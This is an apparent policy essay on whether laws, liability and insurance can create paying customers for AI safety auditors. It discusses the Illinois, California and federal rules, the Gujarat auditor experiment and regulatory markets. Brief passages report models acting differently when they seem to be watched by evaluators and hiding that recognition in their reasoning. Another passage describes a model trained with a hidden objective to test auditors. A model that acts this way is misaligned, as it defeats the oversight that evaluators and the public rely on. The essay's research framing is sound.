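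SB 813 adds a voluntary credential. An auditor that proves its expertise to the state can become an independent verification organization (IVO). The state must try to avoid duplicate work, for instance by letting a company reuse an audit done under a similar standard. An audit may also help a developer that is sued, though the law lets the court decide how much weight to give it.

Apart from that possible benefit in court, these laws add nothing to *b*, *s* or *f* in the purchase condition. Registration and record-keeping will raise auditors' costs, and so probably *p*. The laws could still help the market later if buyers trust registered auditors more readily, or if a future law requires audits and the state already has a list of people who can do them.

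SB 813 originally gave the state until 1 January 2028 to set up the IVO scheme, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Governor Newsom brought the work forward on 18 September. His *Executive Order N-9-26* requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and sets a deadline of 1 December 2027 for the register of auditors. Some summaries confuse the two dates, and Mondaq's gives both for the register. The order binds state agencies and creates no duties for developers.

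### The November proposals would go much further

The order also told the agency to recommend changes to California's safety laws, and Newsom released the agency's report on 18 November 2026. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the main proposals. The state would set minimum safety standards, and developers would need independent testing and verification throughout training, development and release. Officials could order a developer to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

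According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess models continuously and give regulators their full findings. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state could revoke an auditor's licence for lacking independence or skill, and might assign auditors to developers. A surcharge on audit fees would help pay for a public computing cluster.

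This would create far more work for safety companies than the Illinois Act, because testing a model throughout its training takes much longer than reviewing a company's compliance once a year. It would also create demand for tests of the model itself, which is closer to what evaluators such as Apollo and METR do now.

None of these proposals is law. Saxena reported on 26 November, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, that Newsom's staff had drafted legislation and that he wanted it passed before he left office. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, but California's constitution normally makes them wait 30 days before acting on a new bill. Newsom's term ends on 4 January 2027, so he could meet his timetable only if three-quarters of each house agreed to waive the wait or he called a special session.

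The proposals may survive Newsom's departure. The next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). His support makes some new law in 2027 fairly likely, but a bill can lose its audit requirement before it passes, as SB 53 did.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes a 2026 Virginia law that required a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors. Legislators could consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

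### The White House accord is a promise

No federal law makes frontier developers buy safety work. In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, OpenAI and the five other signatories promised four layers of checks. The National Law Review lists them as internal controls, an internal team that tests those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the results.

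The accord includes no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. It doesn't specify who counts as independent, what an auditor must test or whether anyone will publish the findings. A company could therefore meet its promise with either a thorough investigation or a short review by a friendly consultant.

A startup that depends on voluntary agreements like OpenAI's would lose its customers if political attention moved elsewhere. But the accord suggests that writing its steps into law may make sense over time, so the companies that signed it would find it harder to oppose an audit mandate on principle.

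### Could Washington override the states?

Congress could cancel the Illinois audits before the first one, because federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress has tried several times to limit state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from the budget bill.

President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that his December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission claimed in a proposed policy statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. A court could still strike down a state law, but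 Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel one.

Federal pressure has worked better on bills that states had not yet passed. In February 2026, the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it in 2027.

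A federal override of state AI laws might not hurt auditors. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would also have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months, twice as often as Illinois requires. The worst outcome for an auditing company that had hired staff in time for 2028 would be an override without a federal audit requirement.

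In July, the same two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Whether it would have blocked the Illinois audits might have depended on whether a court treated an existing duty as new. On 19 November, Trahan published a revised outline under which a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal one. She has not released the full text, and the bill's sponsors will have to start again when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

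*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats will control both chambers of Congress, with 56 of the 100 senators. This makes Congress less likely to simply override the states. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto any that pass, so a federal audit mandate is also far from certain.

Illinois lets a developer meet the state's requirements by following a federal standard instead, but only if that standard includes independent audits at least as strict. If Congress passed a weaker law that did not override state laws, the Illinois audit requirement would still apply.

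### Arguments for and against a mandate

A mandate can require developers to buy an audit that is worth far more to the public than to them, like the $20 million audit at the start of this reference. It also puts the same cost on every large developer, so careful companies aren't at a disadvantage.

Supporters often point to financial audits. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI laws, argues that markets can trust large companies' accounts because outside firms stake their reputations on checking them. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. The example also weakens the argument, because Andersen was Enron's paid outside auditor throughout the fraud.

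*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, argues for outside checks because governments don't yet know which rules will work. If they regulate AI too early, they may lock in ineffective rules, and if they wait, people may get hurt. The report therefore favours letting developers design their own safety practices while governments gather evidence and verify companies' claims. It concludes that California needs more capacity for evaluation and assessment.

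Industry groups object to the cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, estimated in 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster use of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is almost no help in judging what audits of a few frontier developers would cost.

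At a debate on 1 December, CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, warned more narrowly that inconsistent state rules cost small businesses the most (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The Illinois audit doesn't apply to small businesses. At the assumed price of $5 million, an audit would cost the smallest company it covers 1% of its revenue, and a company with revenue of $50 billion 0.01%. If auditors had to approve a model before its release, the delay could cost much more than the fee. A yearly audit avoids this problem, but California's proposal for testing throughout development might not.

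There is also a good argument that the methods aren't ready. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intend, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. Malackowski and Malackowski complain that the Illinois Act requires an audit by a profession that doesn't yet exist.

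The Illinois audit partly avoids this difficulty because checking whether a company kept its promises takes less new science than measuring whether its model is dangerous. However, the public learns less about the danger from a good audit result. If lawmakers wait for better methods before requiring audits, few people will train as auditors because the profession will have no customers. The Illinois audits start about 18 months after the law's signing, which gives auditors some time to prepare but is short for building a profession.

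Frontier AI laws have so far mostly avoided the problem raised by the last common objection, that fifty states could make fifty different sets of rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois closely followed the definitions and thresholds in California's and New York's laws. Crowell & Moring, another law firm, concludes in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that the three states have in effect created a national standard.

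That could change if California adopts its November proposals. The auditor a developer hired for Illinois might lack a California licence, or California might assign a different auditor. The developer would then pay for two largely overlapping audits. Safety companies would earn more, but the second audit might reduce risk very little. California could avoid most of the waste by accepting the relevant parts of an Illinois audit, as SB 813 already encourages for similar work.

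### Which rules create a paying customer?

The table gives the position in early December 2026. A paying customer here means a developer that must buy safety work from an outsider.

| Rule | What it compels | From when | Maximum penalty | Does it create a paying customer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluation of models with systemic risk, with exceptions | In use since August 2025 | None for breaking the Code itself, but fines under the AI Act may apply | **Partly, now**: only signatories, and they need not pay the evaluator |
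| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly outside audit of large frontier developers | 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | **Yes, from 2028** |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Outside approval for medical devices and some biometric systems, self-certification for most other uses | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 3% of turnover or €15 million | **Yes, from those dates**, but with little bearing on catastrophic risk |
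| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Testing and risk reduction, which staff can do | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of turnover or €15 million | No |
| California SB 53 | A published framework that the developer must follow, and incident reports | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act | A published framework that the developer must follow, and incident reports | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
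| California AB 1405 | Registration of auditors | Register due by 1 December 2027, compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement | No |
| California SB 813 | Nothing for developers; auditors can apply to become IVOs | Criteria due by 1 May 2027 | Loss of IVO status | No |
| Executive Order N-9-26 | Work by state agencies | 18 September 2026 | None | No |
| White House accord | Nothing legally; companies promise to use an outside auditor or evaluator | 29 September 2026 | None | No, though it may encourage voluntary purchases |
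| California's November proposals | Independent testing throughout development | No date, needs legislation | Not yet set | Not unless legislators pass them |

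## Would mandatory audits create a large market, and would they reduce risk?

The Illinois audits will give safety companies guaranteed customers from 2028, but probably only about ten. At any likely price, that is a small market by venture capital standards. A law requiring thousands of businesses to audit the AI they use would create a larger market, though mostly for work unrelated to catastrophic risk. Whether audits make AI safer depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. In an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, a reform that changed both and added checks on the auditors' work cut false reports by about 80% and reduced pollution.

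### How much would frontier audits be worth?

Suppose a law covers ten frontier developers and each buys one audit a year. The table shows the size of that market at three assumed fees. A company valued at ten times its annual revenue needs $100 million in revenue to sell for $1 billion.

| Fee per developer | Whole market | Sales needed for a $1 billion exit |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $10 million | Ten times the market |
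| $5 million | $50 million | Twice the market |
| $20 million | $200 million | Half the market |

Ten is a reasonable guess for the number of developers. Six companies signed the White House accord, and the draft federal bill of June 2026 would have covered at least four of them. The guess allows for others, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba, if their models pass the Illinois computing threshold.

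The fee is much less certain, because the first Illinois audits are more than a year away. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI, and a team of that size would cost $3 million for a full year at the $500,000 per person assumed earlier. The largest American technology companies pay their financial auditors tens of millions of dollars a year, but those auditors examine the accounts of subsidiaries worldwide. An Illinois auditor will mostly check whether one company followed its own safety framework, so a fee of $1–5 million seems more likely than $20 million.

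A broader law could raise the total. Audits every six months, as in the federal draft, would double the middle case to $100 million. Testing throughout a model's development, as California's advisers propose, might require 40 people at each developer. That would cost $20 million per developer and produce the $200 million market.

Ten times revenue is a high price for an audit firm, however. Buyers pay that much for software companies, which can serve a new customer at little extra cost. Each new audit takes more of the experts' time, and firms that sell expert time are often bought for one or two times revenue. At two times revenue, a $1 billion exit would need $500 million in revenue. An audit firm can still be a good business for its owners, and most accounting firms grew as partnerships, without venture capital.

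### A rule for businesses that use AI

Some proposals would reach far more companies. One is California's AB 1018, which was awaiting a vote in the state Senate in July 2026. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill would make developers hire independent auditors for automated systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to employ. If a similar rule covered 10,000 businesses that use AI and each paid $50,000 a year, the market would be worth $500 million, ten times the middle case for frontier developers. Auditors could also reuse much of their software across customers, which would make the business more attractive to venture investors.

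Far fewer businesses may buy audits than a law seems to cover. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit and publish the results. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because it gives employers wide discretion over whether their tools count. An investor who assumed that all 391 would buy an audit would have overestimated the market about twentyfold.

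Forecasts for the whole field are even less useful here. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) cites a projection that the market for reducing AI risk will be worth $276 billion by 2030, more than 5,000 times the middle case. The paper uses the figure to describe opportunities in insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence across the economy, but very little of that spending would go on checking frontier models for catastrophic risk.

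### What does a company want from an audit it has to buy?

A company will pay more for an auditor who is good at finding problems if it wants to find its own, but it may prefer a less capable auditor if it needs the audit only to satisfy the law.

Suppose a careful auditor charges $5 million and has a 40% chance of reporting a problem that would cost the developer $20 million in repairs, delays and bad publicity. A lenient auditor charges $2 million and has a 5% chance of reporting the same problem. The developer's expected cost is $13 million with the careful auditor and $3 million with the lenient one. Either report satisfies the law, so *f* in the purchase condition is the same for both, and the developer expects to save $10 million by choosing the lenient auditor. A developer that is worried enough about the problem may still choose the careful auditor, but it might have hired that auditor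 without a law.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when a regulator takes this choice away. Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could not serve the same factory for more than three years in a row. A factory that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

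Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile factory, the most common kind in the study. Many auditors were apparently skipping some measurements. The regulator thought the reports were too unreliable to use and barely read them.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system for two years, while the rest kept the old one.

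| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | The regulator could withdraw its certificate | Independent engineers also repeated a random 20% of readings, without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on accuracy |
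| Audits that falsely reported compliance | 29% | About 6% |

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the old system's problem was its incentives more than a shortage of honest auditors.

Factories also polluted less under the new system. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, a modest fall compared with the differences between factories. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts because they faced the harshest penalties if an audit reported their pollution honestly. The regulator reserved those penalties for factories far above the limit.

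Duflo and colleagues introduced these changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without the repeat readings, a factory could pay its assigned auditor on the side. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business. And if the fee did not cover the cost of the work, auditors could not do it properly. They caution that the result may not hold in other industries or countries.

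Competition had pushed the price of a Gujarat audit below the cost of doing the work, and the reform nearly doubled that price. A law that requires honest audits could therefore create a larger market than one that accepts any signed report. But the reform did not bring in more customers. About three in ten factories filed no audit under either system.

A frontier AI developer in Illinois writes most of the framework that its auditor will check, so it can make the audit easier to pass by promising less or, most effectively, by keeping its promises vague. Gujarat's factories lacked this option because the state set their pollution limits. California's November proposals would remove much of this option because the state would set minimum standards.

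### What happened in financial auditing

Every company listed on an American stock exchange must hire an outside auditor, which gives accounting firms a permanent market. The company still chooses and pays the auditor. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created an oversight board that decides who may audit listed companies, investigates bad audits and imposes fines. Duflo and colleagues recount that three former heads of the US financial regulator also wanted to force companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

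The board re-examines a sample of audits every year. In its 2023 inspections, it found that about 46% of the audits lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. The board picks many audits because they are riskier, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and a company's accounts can be correct even if its auditor did too little work. Still, these gaps occurred in a well-paid profession with detailed standards and more than twenty years of inspections. AI auditors will start with much less, so a state that requires AI audits should expect to pay for checking the auditors too.

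### Who should choose and pay AI auditors?

Most AI evaluators work under contracts with the companies they test. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator who wrote the law on registering auditors, says evaluators have told her they need to be careful because they want the developers to let them back in (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). In October 2026, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, according to CalMatters.

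METR takes no money from AI companies, so the pressure that Saurous described must come mainly from its need for access. A developer can decide which models an evaluator sees, how early and in how much detail. According to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*, METR had only "limited access" to information about OpenAI's o3 model when testing it and could not fully interpret the results. Changing who pays would not solve this problem unless evaluators also had a legal right to see what they need.

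The small number of AI developers gives auditors more reason to please their clients. An auditor in Gujarat who lost one factory as a client could look for work at hundreds of others, but if there are only ten AI developers, an auditor who upsets one may lose a tenth of the market.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares AI audits to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond sellers paid for the ratings and could shop around for a good one. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business to lose.

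Siegel-Singh, like Anthropic, wants evaluators to be paid from a shared fund. This would stop a developer from withholding payment, but a developer that chose its own evaluator could still pick a lenient one. California's advisers suggest that the state consider assigning the evaluations itself. Together, these ideas would reproduce the first half of the Gujarat reform. Illinois has not gone as far, and an auditor there who writes a harsh report can still lose the contract the following year.

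In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff, and to let evaluators control what they publish. This could provide a check similar to Gujarat's repeat readings, because a lenient report is more likely to stand out if two groups test the same model. However, the developers, or a shared fund, would pay for some of the work twice.

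Good access can weaken an auditor's independence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors need to talk to staff because a million documents are as useless to them as none. But Krywko also reports, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that Chiodo objects to Anthropic's plan to embed evaluators in its offices. He argues that an auditor who has a desk there and joins Friday drinks soon finds it hard to criticise people who have become friends. Anthropic would also keep the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from the evaluators' reports, though it promises not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Rotating evaluators regularly would help limit such friendships, and an outside body could decide what a developer may remove.

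### Could auditors compete without becoming lenient?

If the state assigns every auditor at a fixed price, auditors have little reason to find cheaper or better methods. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a way to keep competition. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, was one of the four experts who advised on California's November proposals. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. Their scheme has four steps:

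1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which can be companies or non-profits, if they show that their methods achieve that outcome.
3. Each business must buy regulation from one of them, but can choose which one and can switch.
4. The government keeps testing the private regulators, and can suspend or withdraw the licence of any that fails.

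A private regulator could do more than an auditor normally does, such as setting technical requirements for its clients and fining them. Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency rather than on how well they protect the public, because all of them would have to meet the government's standard to keep their licences. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of the proposal, already included this requirement.

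Hadfield and Clark apply the scheme to biological weapons. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a paid contract with a licensed red-teaming company. An expert group would license companies whose tests justify high confidence that a model doesn't make it easier for terrorists to produce dangerous toxins. The experts would rely largely on judgment at first and add specific measurements as the science improved. Hadfield and Clark expect the guaranteed demand to attract money, with non-profit evaluators either raising much larger donations or becoming startups and seeking investment.

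Developers might switch to whichever private regulator was easiest on them. Gujarat's auditors could also lose their certificates, yet more than a quarter of their audits were false. The scheme therefore works only if the government is good at catching weak regulators and willing to shut them down. Hadfield and Clark accept that the scheme needs technical expertise in government and enough business to support several competing regulators.

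Frontier AI may not provide enough business to support several private regulators. If five shared the $50 million market equally, each would earn $10 million a year. That would pay for 20 people at $500,000 each, with nothing left for research. Hadfield and Clark hope that private regulators would get licences in many countries, which would help in industries where each country has different companies. But the same ten or so frontier developers operate almost everywhere, so a licence in another country might bring extra fees but few new customers.

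It is also hard to say what the government would measure, because AI catastrophes, unlike car accidents, are too rare to show which regulator is doing a good job. One answer is to plant problems and see which regulators find them. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by the economist David Rahman that an employer can test a monitor by secretly changing something and seeing whether the monitor reports it.

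Researchers at Anthropic did something similar in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams could examine the model's internals and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. A government could use models like this to test auditors before licensing them and to retest them later without warning. The exercise also supports the evaluators' demand for better access, although four teams are a very small sample. An auditor who finds planted flaws might still miss one that arose naturally in training.

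### Are the methods good enough?

Many critics think it is too early to require audits because nobody knows how to show that a frontier model is safe. Krywko reports that experts have no agreed standard for a rigorous audit. Industry groups made a similar point in a letter opposing California's registration bill, which called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked sufficient standards and resources. These groups have an interest in avoiding audits, but METR's difficulty in hiring suggests that they are right about the shortage of people. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, and the developers are competing for the same experts.

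Models can also behave differently when an evaluator is watching. In August 2026 Transluce, one of the groups now assessing OpenAI, reported giving frontier models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when they seemed to be talking to an AI company's employee. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the problem harder to detect. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says the field doesn't really know how to solve it.

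Chiodo suggests sampling a model's behavior when nothing indicates that it is being tested. Steinhardt replies that checking a random sample of ordinary use won't reveal new problems before they happen. This limitation matters most for catastrophic risk, where the first failure could itself be catastrophic.

A precise standard can still measure the wrong thing. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard for chatbots and similar services that requires a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer. To pass, the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked, so a model tested on all 500 could answer 25 and still pass. That may be tolerable if the answers are rude or politically sensitive, but not if even one gives complete instructions for a biological weapon.

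A legal requirement can also make a company less willing to learn from its audit. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they are assessed only to satisfy a law. This makes it harder for an assessor to win support for deeper changes. For example, a safety team that used to ask an evaluator to look for the worst problems might start consulting its lawyers about what it has to show the evaluator.

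The best reply to the objection that audit methods are immature is that developers already rely on the same methods to test their own models. A test that can't reliably detect a deceptive model will have that flaw no matter who runs it, but without an outside auditor, the public also has to trust the developer's account of the results. Auditors can also check whether a developer kept its promises, and they can use existing methods to check whether thieves could steal the model and whether staff can shut it down.

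Lawmakers can also ask auditors to review a developer's claims about risk, which is a more modest task than certifying that a model is safe. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that independent evaluators review each developer's report on its own risks and publish any disagreement with its main claims. An auditor can do this honestly even when the evidence is poor, by explaining which dangers nobody has managed to test. A simple pass would be riskier because officials and customers might take it as proof that the model is safe.

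Hadfield and Clark add that better methods will come sooner if someone has to pay for them. After the 2008 financial crisis, new reporting rules created demand for automated compliance tools, which private companies largely supplied. But those tools mostly used existing techniques to apply written rules. Detecting a model that hides its intentions is a research problem. As with wind power, guaranteed customers may not be enough to solve it, and research grants may still have to fund the work.

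Better audits can be worth their price even if they reduce risk only slightly. Paying $5 million instead of $1 million for each of ten audits a year costs an extra $40 million. For a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, the extra money is well spent if it lowers the yearly chance by more than one in 25,000. Nobody could observe a change that small, so a government would have to judge auditors by how many planted flaws they find and by whether developers fix the real flaws the auditors report.

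## Can liability and insurance make safety worth buying?

An audit law has to specify what developers must buy, while liability leaves that choice to them. A developer that expects to pay for the harm its models cause has a reason to buy whatever prevents that harm most cheaply. This can work well for harm the developer can afford. But a catastrophe could cost many times what any developer owns, and many insurers are removing AI coverage from their ordinary policies.

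### How lawsuits lead to purchases

Suppose a developer's agents keep breaking into other companies' systems, and courts make the developer pay $60 million a year in damages. A monitor that costs $10 million a year would prevent a third of the break-ins. In the purchase condition, *f* is $20 million and *p* is $10 million, so the developer buys the monitor, and no regulator needs to know that the product exists.

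The size of *f* depends on the legal rule. Under negligence, the usual American rule, victims must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it was careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, compares frontier AI to dynamite blasting and pet tigers, which American law already subjects to strict liability. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, adds that strict liability would spare juries from deciding what reasonable care means in cutting-edge research.

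The law professor Ryan Calo says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence law can still push developers towards better testing, as it has in computer security. Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability could discourage open-source models and lead AI companies to enter their customers' businesses.

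### When the harm exceeds what the developer owns

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay all the damages a court could award. Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion and a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. A safeguard that halves this chance prevents $500 million of expected harm a year (0.05% × $1 trillion). But the developer can't lose more than it owns, so the safeguard reduces its own expected losses by only $25 million a year (0.05% × $50 billion), even if every victim wins in court. If the safeguard costs $100 million a year, the developer will turn it down, although it is worth five times that to society.

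A larger disaster widens the gap. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. If the developer's disaster were that large, the safeguard would be worth $8 billion a year to society but still only $25 million to the developer.

Negligence can sometimes give a developer a stronger incentive to buy a safeguard than strict liability, which reformers usually prefer. Without the safeguard, the developer's expected liability is $50 million a year. Under strict liability, the safeguard removes half of that, so the developer would pay up to $25 million a year for it. Under negligence, buying the safeguard removes all of the liability if courts accept it as reasonable care, so the developer would pay up to $50 million. This advantage disappears if victims can't prove what the developer should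 have done, which is likely while the field has few agreed practices.

Character.AI, which added safety features after families sued it, is a much smaller example of a company that may not be able to pay. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. After it and Google agreed to settle several of the families' lawsuits, it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets* (2026). Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that it listed assets of $50 million to $100 million and hopes to resolve its remaining legal claims through the bankruptcy. Anyone who still has a claim may have to share what is left with other creditors. The lawsuits were only part of the company's trouble, since it was also losing $8–9 million a month on computing and staff.

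### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two weaknesses in American law: victims must prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes that courts charge developers for catastrophic risk when deciding smaller cases, while the developers can still pay.

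Suppose the same developer also has a 10% chance each year of a near miss, such as an escaped agent that does $100 million of damage, and the safeguard halves that chance too. The developer would be unable to pay $950 billion of the damages from a catastrophe, an expected shortfall of $950 million a year. To recover that shortfall through near misses, courts would add $9.5 billion ($950 million ÷ 10%) in punitive damages to each one. The safeguard would then save the developer an expected $475 million a year in punitive damages and $25 million in liability for the catastrophe itself. Together these savings equal the full $500 million, leaving aside ordinary compensation for the near misses, so the developer would buy the safeguard.

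American courts could hardly award that much today. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. With punitive damages of $900 million, nine times the $100 million in compensation, the safeguard would be worth only $70 million to the developer. The proposal also works only if near misses are fairly common. If the chance of one were 1% a year, each award would have to be $95 billion, more than the developer owns. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. If it settled on 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the award would be a tenth as large.

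A developer might also learn to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe much less likely. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that liability could give companies strong incentives to eliminate these warning shots. He would therefore set the highest damages for smaller harms whose prevention also reduces the uninsurable risk. A company would owe large damages if its agent escaped from a test, but not if its chatbot insulted someone. Courts would need to know which precautions against small failures also help prevent large ones, and researchers haven't settled that even for coding monitors.

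### Making developers pay for one another

If a frontier developer can't pay for all the harm it is responsible for, Friedman would make the other frontier developers cover the rest. He bases this on American guaranty funds, through which insurers pay a failed insurer's customers. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is.

If ten developers each own $50 billion, victims could recover up to $500 billion, half of the $1 trillion. A developer acting alone would still save only $25 million by buying the safeguard, because it can lose at most $50 billion. The other nine would save $225 million between them, so they would have reason to help pay for the safeguard or insist on it. If all ten have the same risk and adopt the safeguard, each saves $250 million a year, more than the $100 million price.

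Shared liability could therefore bring customers to safety companies, but only if competing developers agree to cooperate. Friedman expects them to share alignment tools, negotiate outside audits or form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done. He suggests an explicit exemption from antitrust law in case courts object to this cooperation.

Friedman's main answer to the worry that developers will take more risks at their rivals' expense is to make the developer that caused a disaster spend all its own money before its rivals pay anything. A bigger problem is that his suggested measures of riskiness include computing power, the number of parameters in a model and AI revenue. A safeguard changes none of these, so a developer that bought one would owe as much for a rival's disaster as before. The rivals might also have less money to pay with than expected, since a catastrophe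 caused by one AI company would probably reduce the value of them all.

### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear model

A state could require developers to insure themselves against harm they couldn't pay for. A Harvard College (2026) notice for a talk by Weil describes a requirement that would grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. If the developer had to buy $200 billion of cover on top of its own assets, and its insurer priced the risk accurately, the safeguard would cut its premium by $100 million a year. Added to the $25 million the safeguard already saves, that would be enough to justify buying it.

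No insurer sells anything close to $200 billion of cover, which is more than the industry usually pays out for natural disasters worldwide in a year. aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company. With $500 million of cover, the safeguard would lower the premium by about $250,000.

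The United States already combines compulsory insurance with shared liability for nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a large reactor must buy $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner pays up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that amount and leaves Congress to decide what to do about the rest.

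Copying these amounts would weaken AI developers' incentive to buy safeguards. The developer in the example would be responsible for about $670 million, through its insurance and its own contribution, so the safeguard would be worth only about $0.3 million to it. The compulsory insurance and shared payments might still be useful without the cap.

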